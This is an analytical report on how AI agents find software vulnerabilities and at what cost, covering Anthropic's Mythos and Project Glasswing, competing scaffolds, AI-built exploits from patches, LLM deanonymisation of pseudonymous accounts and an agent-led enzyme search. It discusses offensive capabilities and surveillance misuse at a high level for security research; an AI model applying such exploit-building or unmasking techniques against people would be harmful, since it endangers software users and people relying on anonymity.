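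A single run of Cloudflare's first system found about half of what several runs found together, and those flaws tended to be the simpler ones. When Cloudflare ran different models on the same code, each found a different share of the flaws. The company now uses one model to search and another to check, so that the checker does not share the searcher's assumptions. The final agent in Anthropic's April search ran the same model as the agents whose reports it judged, so it may have shared some of their errors. Cloudflare declines to estimate how many flaws it misses, because nobody has a complete list to compare with.

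Agents can also repeat themselves within a single run. Martin (2026), in *How Xint Code Reads a Large Codebase*, reports that models left to work in a loop keep returning to the same section of code or the same idea. Xint has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells a scaffold meant to prevent the problem, but Anthropic gives a similar reason for assigning files in advance.

### Recognising a flaw and finding one

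Soon after Anthropic's announcement, Stanislav Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the advantage in this kind of work lies in the system around the model, not the model itself. Fort founded AISLE, which has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Fort gave eight small or cheap models the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw, one of Anthropic's showcase finds, with some explanation of where the function's data came from. All eight detected the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model worked out the whole problem, another got part of the way, and a third labelled the code robust.

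Fort acknowledges that someone had already done the search for these models. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objects that they received detailed context and hints. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the test to looking for a needle in two pieces of straw. The models also raised false alarms. When Fort gave six of them the repaired FreeBSD function, three times each, they reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. At that rate, a search of 10,000 functions would raise more than 6,000 false alarms. The rate for ordinary code may be much lower, because a repaired function is unusually hard to tell apart from the flawed one. But a model that flags nearly every function is of little use in a search, even if it catches every real flaw.

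Semgrep's experiment shows how much isolating the function helped. Given the whole OpenBSD and FreeBSD files, its five models reported the right function as their main finding in three of 80 attempts and mentioned it in another 18. Given only the function, the three commercial models recognised the FreeBSD flaw in all 24 attempts. On OpenBSD, four of the five models usually got most of the explanation right, but Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the flaw every time. Even giving a model the right file helps it considerably, since the search space contains thousands of files. However, Semgrep used a simple request, whereas Anthropic's agents could run the program and revise their ideas, so the experiment does not show how the same models would have performed in Anthropic's scaffold.

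Fort then ran an actual search, described in *System Over Model*, by sending every source file of the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, to OpenAI's smallest model, GPT-5.4 nano. The software gave none of the roughly 35,000 files priority. For each file, the model summarized the risks in one request and looked for flaws in a second, then reviewed each suspected flaw several times. It could search the code for text but could not run anything. The scan, a similar one of OpenBSD and all of the accompanying tests cost under $100 together. That is less than a third of a cent per file, compared with about $20 for each of Anthropic's runs.

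Hundreds of suspected flaws survived the review. Fort's team examined the 30 to 40 that the model rated highest, with help from coding assistants, and reported several. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the project's security team began investigating another, in code about 26 years old. Very cheap models can therefore find unknown flaws without being shown where to look. The cost per real flaw is unknown, because nobody examined most of the candidates and Fort put no price on the checking. The search was so cheap that checking must have made up most of the cost. Fort also concedes that this simple method would probably miss many of the flaws AISLE's full system had found.

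The two companies ran only one test in common, in which they gave GPT-5.4 the whole FreeBSD file. With Semgrep's simple prompt, the model's main finding was correct in two of eight attempts, while Fort's pipeline detected the flaw in three of three. The samples are tiny, and Fort built its pipeline after the flaw had become public, but the results suggest that the prompt and pipeline used with a model can determine whether it finds a flaw it is able to recognise.

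### Model or scaffold

Hou and colleagues at Berkeley tested this more carefully by keeping the model fixed. They gave Sonnet 4.6 the same programs under four arrangements. With a plain request, it found 6 flaws. With a written procedure for listing suspected flaws and then confirming them, it found 7. When it also had to write out the list before going on, it found 11. In the last arrangement, a scaffold enforced the procedure, went through the code file by file and accepted only flaws that a memory-error detector confirmed. The model then found 14, the share of false claims fell from a third to zero, and the cost per flaw fell from $16.74 to $8.43. The total cost was $100 with the plain request and $118 with the scaffold. The scaffold introduced several changes at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered most.

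The Berkeley system normally divides the work between two models. A cheap one, Haiku 4.5, reads every file and lists possible memory errors, many of which are not real. The system removes duplicates, ranks the rest and passes the best to Sonnet 4.6, which tries to build an input that triggers the detector. The researchers ran it on seven programs that OSS-Fuzz had tested for five to eight years. It found 19 previously unknown vulnerabilities for about $300, or $16 each, though the researchers judged about half to be of low severity. On average, reading the files cost $12 per program and confirming the suspected errors cost $31, so confirmation made up over 70% of the cost even though it was automated. The researchers then validated every find by hand and did not count the cost of that work.

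On a benchmark of 100 programs, the same pair of modest models found 175 flaws, while Claude Code, a coding agent running mostly on the stronger Opus 4.7, found 55. Two other coding agents with strong models found 39 and 31. To save money, the researchers told every system which file contained the known flaw. They argue that their own system would have reached that file anyway, since it reads them all, but in a full search the suspicions from that file would compete with those from every other file. The benchmark costs of $6 to $16 per find are recognition costs that leave out reading the other files, unlike the $16 from the seven programs.

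PentesterLab (2026) reports a similar result for a single flaw. An autonomous agent that chose its own path missed the flaw after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens. A model running on a local computer went through the code file by file, using 120 million tokens, and found it every time. Almost every model recognised the flaw once the review reached the right file. One flaw is weak evidence for a general rule, but in this case checking every file worked better than letting an agent choose where to look, whereas Anthropic's swarm might suggest the opposite.

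Cloudflare objects to the simplest way of running many agents, in which a main agent assigns tasks to subagents. A long session fills the model's context window until earlier findings are lost, and a crash can destroy hours of work. This approach also misses flaws that arise between two programs, which were more common than Cloudflare had expected. Cloudflare's replacement stores every result in a database, restarts interrupted tasks, and traces data from one program into the next. Using one agent per file has a milder version of the same problem, because two files can each look sound and still fail together. Anthropic's agents had access to the whole program, so they could investigate a suspected flaw beyond their own file, while Fort's pipeline could only look up pieces of text elsewhere.

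More elaborate scaffolds do not always help. Semgrep concluded that models do better when a conventional scanner first picks out suspicious places, which is what its own product does. Cloudflare connected Semgrep's scanner to its search agents and found that the agents never used it in a month, but read and ran the code instead.

Most of the evidence that the choice of model matters comes from Anthropic, which sells models. In the test on 7,000 entry points, Mythos Preview took complete control of ten programs, while the earlier models took complete control of none. In the forum experiment, a swarm running Opus 4.8 found 41 vulnerabilities and the Mythos swarm found 266, although the two runs may have differed in length. Niels Provos, who added the flawed code to OpenBSD in 1998, reached a more mixed conclusion from outside the company in APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026).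 He used publicly available models to find previously unreported flaws in widely used open-source software. GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, found one that had existed for 18 years, but a smaller model he tried could not carry out the procedure at all.

A model has to be good enough to recognise a flaw, and no scaffold has made up for a model that isn't. Among the flaws a model can recognise, the scaffold largely determines how many it finds and how many false reports it produces. By 2026, publicly available models could already recognise many old flaws in important software. Attackers can also copy a scaffold more easily than a model. Hou and colleagues have published theirs, and so has Fort, whose scanner is a single file of about 1,700 lines. Restricting access to the strongest model therefore delays the discovery of the hardest flaws, such as the one in OpenBSD, more than it delays the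 discovery of others.

### What the later prices measure

Companies that sell this kind of search soon advertised much lower costs than Anthropic's. One of them, depthfirst, reports in *21 Zero-Days in FFmpeg* that its agents found 21 unknown flaws in FFmpeg for about $1,000, without access to Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *An AI agent found 21 zero-days in FFmpeg for $1,000* repeats the company's comparison with Anthropic, which had spent about ten times as much on the same library. That comparison covers only total spending. Carlini and colleagues did not say how many flaws they found in FFmpeg, so outsiders cannot compare the cost per flaw.

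Depthfirst's search appears to have been blind. Its agents covered a codebase of about 1.5 million lines, worked out which parts handled outside data, and found flaws that no earlier announcement could have revealed. Google and Anthropic had already reported other flaws in FFmpeg, which should have made the remaining ones harder to find. The $1,000 covers computing but not the work of the people who built the system.

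Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* claims that the best generally available model once ran for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding a critical flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It reports that a model found the flaw for $43 in July 2026, and that another found it in September in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint dates the failed attempt to May in one place and to eight months earlier in another, and does not say how much of V8's code the models had to examine.

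| Search | Computing cost | Finds | Cost per find | Blind search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, April | under $20,000 | several dozen | $330 to $560 | Yes |
| Seven fuzzed programs, June | about $300 | 19 | $16 | Yes |
| FFmpeg, June | about $1,000 | 21 | $48 | Yes |
| One V8 flaw, September | $4.24 | 1 | $4.24 | Unclear |

The last column matters most for the V8 figure, because Xint pointed the models at a flaw it already knew. The $4.24 therefore resembles the $50 run on OpenBSD, and a searcher without that knowledge would also have to pay for runs on code without flaws. The tenfold fall between July and September is more informative than the price, but it concerns one flaw, chosen by a company that profits from alarm about cheap attacks. The $350 run failed, so it does not give a price for finding the flaw. The cost of finding a particular flaw can drop sharply when a model first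 becomes able to recognise it, while the average cost of finding new flaws falls much more slowly.

The other rows do not form a trend either. They involve different programs, models and standards for what counts as a find, and a flaw that can crash any OpenBSD machine is worth more than most of the 19 from Berkeley. To measure the fall in cost, someone would have to run successive models over the same code, with the same scaffold and total budget, and count everything they found. Another Xint publication, *You Don't Need Mythos*, comes closer to a like-for-like comparison with Anthropic's search. It reports that Xint's standard scan of the same codebases found all of Anthropic's showcase flaws and 12 previously unknown ones. The 12 are better evidence because Xint's test was blind only for flaws that nobody had yet described.

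Provos, who was not selling a scanning service, reports that one investigation of a medium-sized codebase cost $150 with Opus 4.6 and $30 with Sonnet 4.6. GLM 5.1 used nearly three times as many tokens as either but cost about as much as Sonnet. If one investigation in five finds something serious, each serious find costs five times as much, or $150 to $750. That range is closer to Anthropic's figures than the prices per investigation are.

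The independent accounts from autumn 2026 measure effort in time instead of money. Guillardoy and Nickels ran four different pipelines over hundreds of Okta's repositories with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 Cyber, OpenAI's model for security work. They accepted that this would produce duplicates and false alarms, and their engineers needed many weeks to sort, reproduce and report the findings. They got the best results when people who knew the code told the agents where to look. Some incorrect reports still led an expert to a real flaw nearby. At Okta, the agents made skilled labour more productive but did not replace it.

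*I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) shows that an easier target may require little skill. In six hours, Greg Otto, a CyberScoop reporter with no coding experience, used two free models to find a critical flaw in an add-on for WordPress, the website software. More than 40,000 sites used the add-on. We can't tell from one success how often such searches fail, and a reporter who found nothing might not have written about it. But small add-ons like this one are the kind of software that Carlini, Nasr and colleagues expected cheap AI to make worth searching.

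## Project Glasswing: defenders run the same search

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain software on which much of the internet depends. Under this programme, called Project Glasswing, they could search their own code for vulnerabilities before attackers had an equally capable model. Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, explains that access was restricted because no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model, and because other companies would soon build equally capable ones, which meant the defenders' head start would be short.

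Anthropic has since widened access in stages. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reported that from August, a later model, Mythos 5, scanned code for business customers, who received its findings but could not use the model directly. Anthropic then opened its strongest models, with fewer safeguards, to security professionals who pass its checks, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

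The partners have found many flaws, but outsiders can hardly check the results. Within a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. In October, Anthropic said that a survey of only some partners had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, in a statement quoted in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Mozilla reported that it found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model. But companies often repair their own products quietly, and KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the programme.

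### From candidate to patch

Anthropic publishes a running count for the open-source projects. Its models first flag possible flaws, which it calls candidates. One of six outside security firms may then reproduce a candidate, judge its severity and write a report for the project's maintainers. Other candidates go to maintainers without this check, sometimes because the maintainers asked to receive all of them. The maintainers decide whether to write a patch, and users have to install any patch they release.

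The table compares the first count with Anthropic's (2026) count for 2 November. Some of the May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) and Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside firms had checked | 1,900 | 6,376 |
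| Real flaws among those | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reports without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patches known to Anthropic | 97 | 629 |

Dividing the last row by the first gives 1.7% for November. Shostack similarly compares 23,019 finds with 88 advisories. Neither comparison measures the share of real flaws that maintainers repair, because the rows do not follow one group of flaws from stage to stage.

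The accuracy figures come from a favourable sample. In May, Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of its candidates as high or critical, and reviewers examined 1,752 of those. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but agreed that only 1,094 were high or critical. The other 16,817 candidates had lower ratings, and hardly any had been checked. Help Net Security also reports a caution from Echo, a company that sells software security, that the firms probably did not receive a random selection, so the rate may mainly describe the best candidates. By November the firms had examined only 17% of the total.

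The reports are also not a subset of the confirmed flaws. Nearly two thirds of the reports in the November count had not gone through the outside check, so some may be false. The firms had reported only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed flaws to maintainers. Some of the rest were already known, and Anthropic had not reported many others because it and the firms lacked the staff.

Patches also lag behind reports. In May, most of the reports were recent, and developers by convention get 90 days to repair a flaw before its finder publishes the details. Anthropic gave this as one reason for the low number of patches, along with fixes it had failed to notice and maintainers who were already overloaded. The timing of the reports explains less now, because even if all 629 patches known in November had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have patched only 39% of those flaws in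 more than five months. Counting unnoticed fixes and removing duplicate reports would raise that percentage, but many of the 629 patches probably went to flaws reported later, which would lower it.

Anthropic also reported in May that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. That average presumably excludes flaws that were still unpatched.

### Duplicates and unrecorded fixes

The sharpest criticism came on 9 November from VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Among 37,966 findings, VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity counted 217 fixes, only 15 more than in early September, and called the result a staggering failure.

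The 217 figure comes from Anthropic's public ledger, which lists individual findings that the company has reported or plans to report. KIberblick compared the ledger with the running count and found that the 217 entries marked "fixed" are part of the 629 patches. VulnCheck therefore used the narrower of two published figures. Even 629 may be too low, because some maintainers release fixes without an advisory and Anthropic has to look for those itself, using Claude.

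VulnCheck's point about duplicates is better supported, though it appears to misread their cause. The ledger had two duplicates in September and more than 1,650 in November. VulnCheck sees the increase as confirming its earlier warning that other people would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. Anthropic can mark a finding that matches an already known flaw as withdrawn, and there were 419 withdrawals of all kinds. Most of the repeated findings therefore came from Anthropic's own models finding the same flaws more than once.

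Maintainers received many of these duplicates. By early October, Anthropic had sent them nearly 5,000 unchecked reports. The November count was only 3,225, because Anthropic had stopped counting duplicates and some findings it had withdrawn. So well over a thousand of the earlier reports were probably duplicates or later withdrawn. An outside firm might have caught these before any maintainer spent time on them.

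Counting duplicate reports separately makes maintainers look slower than they are, because one patch fixes a flaw however many reports describe it. The accuracy rate counts duplicates as real flaws, along with flaws that maintainers will never fix because they are in code attackers can't normally reach. A rate of 94.2% can therefore be correct by Anthropic's definition even though a smaller share of the finds gives maintainers anything new to fix.

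### What maintainers make of the reports

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, has published results for one batch of Anthropic's reports. Stenberg rejected 19 of the 34 reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six, all of low severity, and had not yet decided on the other nine. So 76% of the decided reports were wrong, compared with 6% of those that the outside firms examined. Both rates could be accurate, because VulnCheck attributes the curl reports to OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that sends findings to maintainers without human review, and because a maintainer may reject a fault that an outside firm would count as real. One project's results can't establish how many of the 30,000 unchecked candidates are real, but they make it unsafe to assume that 94% are.

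Maintainers also disagree with the models' severity ratings. Help Net Security describes 27 flaws that had entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, known as CVEs, by the time of Echo's analysis. Mythos Preview had rated eight of them critical, but only one kept that rating after independent scoring and the maintainers' own assessments. In one case, the model had described an attacker taking control of other users' work in Temporal Server, a program that coordinates long-running tasks. Temporal's maintainers rated the flaw low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal password or key. Anthropic's hired reviewers had agreed with the model's ratings far more often in the earlier sample of 198 reports. Maintainers know more about how people run their software, which may explain much of the difference.

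Maintainers with too many reports have to choose where to start, so wrong ratings waste their time. If the model labels most findings as urgent, its labels no longer help them choose.

OSS Scanner began in October in response to the shortage of reviewers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 candidates, of which people had examined about 6,000. Less than four weeks later there were almost 38,000 candidates, but people had examined only a few hundred more. The service lets maintainers who can handle more reports receive them immediately, without waiting for a reviewer, but the maintainers then have to check the reports themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* acknowledges that many projects already have more reports than they can handle and says the service is meant for those that are keeping up.

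### The cost of closing a flaw

An attacker can pay to run the same search as a defender on the same public code, and can stop at the first useful find. The defender has to check the finds, fix the code without breaking anything else, release a new version and get users to install it.

The invented program from the first section has 10,000 files and 25 real flaws, and each check costs $10. Suppose each repair costs $2,000 in developer time.

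| | Defender, per flaw closed | Attacker, for the first flaw |
|---|---|---|
| At $2 an agent | $3,000 | about $960 |
| With free computing | $2,200 | about $190 |

If computing were free, the defender's cost would fall by 27% and the attacker's by 80%, because the defender spends most of its money on people. The attacker still has to build an exploit, but models can increasingly do that too. Neither column includes the time users take to install the patch.

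In Glasswing, the shortage of labour has produced a growing queue. Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of reports rose by about 21 a day and the number of known patches by about three a day, so reports without a known patch increased from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of these reports need no repair, and Anthropic will have missed some fixes, but a faster search would only have lengthened the queue. Several maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to send reports more slowly.

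Flaws get fixed faster when the people searching for them own the code. Companies using Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial scanning tool, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks, over 20 times the number of open-source patches then known. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to ownership, since a company can fix its own code without waiting for volunteers. The tool also proposes fixes, which can reduce the work of repair, but The Hacker News notes that patches written by AI can introduce new flaws, so someone still has to review them.

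Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* lists $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations and announces a $35 million fund of Claude credits. The credits can pay for sorting reports and drafting patches, but not for a volunteer's wages. In a July 2026 survey by Echo, 37% of more than 80 security leaders said the main barrier to securing the software they depend on was finding more flaws than they could fix. Only 11% planned to spend next on finding more. Echo has a commercial interest in the subject, but the answers are consistent with the backlog of flaws waiting to be fixed.

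### From patch or rumour to exploit

A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so they no longer have to search thousands of files, and N in the cost formula falls to one or a few. Building an exploit from a patch used to take an expert days or weeks, which gave users time to update. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit.

In June 2026, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much of that time remained in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*. An N-day is a publicly known flaw that some users have not yet patched. The researchers gave several models 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages. Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of the flaws in about 12 hours, the first in under an hour. The typical fix had been visible in Mozilla's public code for 19 days before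 users received it in a new release. The researchers tested this part of Firefox on its own, so an attack on the complete browser would have needed more work.

The second test used 21 flaws in the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft does not publish. Mythos Preview produced eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at a cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 each. All eight require the attacker to already have access to the machine. Microsoft had described 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to lead to attacks, but the model triggered 13 of those 14. Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes a week to offer a patch to 90% of a company's machines, and forces a restart on day 11. Xiao and colleagues estimate that the model would have finished all eight exploits before any machine received the update.

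Both tests covered one stage of an attack, producing the exploit. A criminal also has to find victims, get the exploit to them and avoid detection. But producing the exploit used to be the stage that depended most on scarce expertise, and in these tests it took only hours of computing.

They also support restricting the strongest model. Anthropic's publicly available models, with their safeguards switched off, could trigger many of the same flaws, but the best of them built only two of the Firefox exploits, and none completed a Windows exploit. In June 2026 the gap between Mythos Preview and public models was much wider for building exploits than for recognising flaws. That gap will close once somebody releases a comparable model without effective safeguards.

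Attackers may not need to wait for a patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes the open-source developer Anil Madhavapeddy, whose agents found an exploitable flaw before a public patch existed, starting from a rough idea of what it concerned. A rough idea narrows the search less than a patch does, but perhaps enough to make the search cheap. This is one expert's experience, and it doesn't show how often such searches fail.

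If it is typical, it undermines the embargo, the period in which developers who know about a flaw keep it private while they prepare a fix. An embargo works only if outsiders who hear that something is wrong with a program, but not what, don't find the flaw before the fix is ready. Large projects share the news with many people, any of whom may let a hint slip. The programmer Simon Willison, whom Schneier also quotes, concludes that open-source communities need new procedures.

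The obvious alternatives also have drawbacks. A shorter embargo leaves less time for a hint to leak, but maintainers with a long queue would miss more deadlines, and details would become public before a fix existed. Telling fewer people reduces the risk of a leak but leaves fewer people to write and test the patch. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public. This saves labour and keeps private handling for the worst flaws. But it relies on somebody judging severity correctly before the report becomes public, and models and maintainers often rate it differently.

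### Whether defenders gain in the end

Anthropic predicts that models like Mythos Preview will eventually make software far more secure, because developers will catch flaws before they release their code. It expects a dangerous period first, while searchers find flaws quickly and developers patch them slowly. ClusterFuzz is a precedent for catching flaws before release. A flaw that never reaches users needs no embargo, and attackers learn nothing useful from its patch.

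Old code is the harder problem. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders gain once they find and close most of the flaws in a system. There is no sign yet in the Glasswing figures that undiscovered flaws are running out. Anthropic's count of candidate flaws grew by about 3,100 between May and early September, when *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) put it at 26,153. It then grew by almost 12,000 in two months. Newer models, more scanning and uncounted duplicates could all explain the acceleration, so we can't tell from the count how many flaws remain. A better test would be to scan the same projects repeatedly with the same budget and see whether the number of new, confirmed flaws falls.

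VulnCheck doubts that the danger was as great as Anthropic suggested. It attributes 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of those published in 2026 by early November, and knows of attacks using only two. That is weak evidence that the flaws were harmless, because attacks often go unnoticed and defenders may have patched flaws before criminals learned of them, as Anthropic intended. But the low number doesn't show that Glasswing prevented attacks either, since nobody knows how many of the flaws criminals would otherwise have found. The wider surge in recorded flaws is also much larger than Anthropic's published share. In *AI Vulnerability Finding*, Schneier (2026) endorsed a comment in November that 3% of all critical flaws ever recorded had been recorded in the previous month.

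Garrity also objects that Anthropic announced thousands of serious flaws in April with little evidence. Anthropic says it withholds details because attackers could use them before users install a patch. Its ledger, which dates from May, partly answers the objection. For each finding, it shows a code computed from the full description, so anyone can check that the description is unchanged once Anthropic publishes it. This proves that Anthropic had the description when it published the code, but not that the flaw was real or serious. The ledger also covers fewer than a fifth of the candidates. Poireault asked Anthropic to respond to Garrity's November criticisms but had received no answer when *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) was published on 11 November.

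The dangerous period will last longer for some kinds of software than for others. Firefox downloads its own updates and needs only a restart, and Mozilla now ships minor releases roughly weekly instead of monthly. Industrial control systems and medical devices may have to wait for a maintenance window or for the manufacturer to supply new software. When a component they share with other products receives a patch, attackers can study it the same day, while the owners may have nothing to install for months.

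## Searches of people and of DNA databases

Software is unusually easy to search because a detector can confirm many memory errors with almost no effort. In 2026, two searches tested agents on other material. In one, researchers had agents identify the people behind pseudonymous online accounts. In the other, agents looked for unknown enzyme systems in DNA databases. In both searches, agents individually examined far more cases than human experts practically could have, but finds were much harder to confirm in biology.

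### Who is behind an account

Many people post online under invented names. A patient investigator could often identify them from what they mention about their jobs, cities and interests. But this can take hours per person, so few people outside high-profile cases have had to worry about it. This protection is known as practical obscurity. Herley gave a similar explanation for why most internet users escaped targeted attacks.

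Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how well an AI agent with web search could identify users of the technology forum Hacker News. They chose 338 users who had linked their own LinkedIn pages, so that they could check the agent's answers, and removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to name nearly all the others. It therefore identified 67% of the users (its recall), and 90% of the names it gave were right (its precision).

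Each profile cost $1 to $4 to investigate, or $1.50 to $6 per correct identification once failures are included. If a human investigator needed three hours per profile and earned $30 an hour, investigating 100,000 profiles would cost $9 million, compared with $100,000 to $400,000 for the agent. The main change is the lower price, since the models use the same clues that a skilled investigator would notice.

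These users were probably easier to identify than most, since people who publish a link to their real name have little reason to hide. On two smaller groups from the discussion site Reddit, recall was 25 to 52% and precision 72 to 90%. The researchers also tested the agent on 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic had published with some identifying details removed. The agent named 11 of them. There was no answer key, so the researchers compared each name with the transcript and judged nine to be correct, though they could not fully verify them. Those nine identifications cost roughly $4 to $15 each.

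In larger tests, the models matched one set of profiles against another without searching the web. Given 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, they found the right account for 45% of the people at 99% precision, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method. For Reddit, Lermen and colleagues split each user's posts into two artificial accounts, so they knew which ones belonged together. They could match a third of 5,000 users at 99% precision, even when the two halves were a year apart.

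People who reveal little are still fairly hard to identify. When the models had only film reviews from different Reddit forums, they matched 2.8% of users at 99% precision. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of the users who had discussed only one film in both places, but 48% of those who had discussed ten or more.

### When few accounts have a match

In most of these tests everyone had a match, but in a real search many people would not, and each of them could produce a false alarm. Herley argued that false alarms make rare targets too expensive to look for. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method would still find about 9% of the people who could be matched, at 90% precision.

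The researchers tested too few accounts to establish that the search would maintain 90% precision across a million accounts. Of those million, 100 would have a match, and the search would find nine of them. To keep precision at 90%, it could give only one wrong answer for the other 999,900. The researchers tested 5,000 accounts without a match. A single false alarm among those would have implied about 200 per million, so the estimate must rest on their having seen none. But a method that produced 600 false alarms per million would still have about a 5% chance of producing none in 5,000 tries. At that rate, the search would return nine correct names and about 600 wrong ones.

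A high error rate might not deter everyone. A fraudster who writes to the wrong person loses almost nothing, and a government that punishes the wrong person may not lose much either, even though it can do that person great harm.

Lermen and colleagues name the surveillance of dissidents as one possible use of their results. People have already tried to use Claude for related work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, mentions surveillance systems "built to identify and monitor dissidents". Identifying unknown dissidents might involve an exhaustive search of a population. Monitoring can mean following people the authorities already know, and its cost then depends on how many people are watched and for how long. Because the description fits both, it doesn't show that anybody used agents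 to examine a whole population person by person. It also doesn't show how common such systems are, because Anthropic selected its most notable cases.

Restricting the strongest models would not have prevented these uses. The surveillance cases involved none of Anthropic's Mythos-class models, and the deanonymisation study used models that anyone could pay for. According to the study, AI companies probably cannot reliably block such searches, because the work consists of ordinary-looking summarising, searching and ranking.

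### 950 agents and a DNA database

Biologists have a similar shortage of expert attention. DNA databases now double in size every four years, according to the Anthropic team's own paper, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues). Conventional software can sort the contents by features specified in advance, but it misses oddities that nobody thought to specify. Experts therefore have to look through the results at the end of a survey, and their number does not grow with the data.

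*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a team asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The search took 21.5 hours, 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million tokens. For each task, one agent did the work and another reviewed it. The agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

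The agents cannot have read the whole database, since they had only about one token for every nine clusters. Ordinary software must have filtered out most of the clusters, leaving the agents a much smaller set to judge. Even so, they used about 11 million tokens per report, roughly a hundred times as many as Anthropic's swarm used per software vulnerability. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, the whole search would have cost about $4,300, or $230 per report.

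One report described a system, found in viruses that infect bacteria, made up of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. An AI agent found them while reading the raw DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme, then counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. A conventional survey could easily have missed the pattern if its software had not been programmed to look for it.

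### Who found it first, and with how much help

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the discovery on 23 September and credited it to Claude, working with "only high-level direction from our scientists". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that unpublished work there had already described the same system. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) mentions researchers who say they had studied these structures since 2022.

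Mestre had kept dissertation drafts and analyses in a private Claude account, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). This raised the possibility that Claude had learned of the pattern from Mestre. Anthropic denied this in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), saying that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them. Mestre does not allege deliberate copying, and thinks it more likely that the search relied on more human direction and existing knowledge than Anthropic's account suggests. Outsiders cannot compare the two findings until the Copenhagen team publishes its own. The agents' literature search could find only published work, so it could not have settled the matter either.

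The disagreement over human help matters more for the cost. Anthropic says its scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the later laboratory work. Recul quotes the biologist Ilya Finkelstein as pointing out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Both accounts can be true. Nobody needed to intervene during the 21.5 hours, but experts had already chosen a family of enzymes known to yield useful tools, and Anthropic's biology team also works on training Claude in biology. The token count leaves out the cost of that expertise, and a search without it might have had to be far broader.

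### What it costs to confirm a find

Software can confirm that the pattern exists by counting the repeats, which takes little computation, but finding out what the pattern does takes experiments. Anthropic's scientists showed that the row of repeats produces a set of distinct short RNAs. Constantin reports that in published data from one virus, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. The scientists had not shown that the enzyme was active or that it worked on those RNAs. Anthropic still described the system's function as unknown on 28 October, five weeks after the announcement.

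Some biologists think this means the discovery has yet to happen. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, cites a widely shared post arguing that finding a strange cluster of genes is often the easy part. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, was more positive and told reporters that the result deserved further study.

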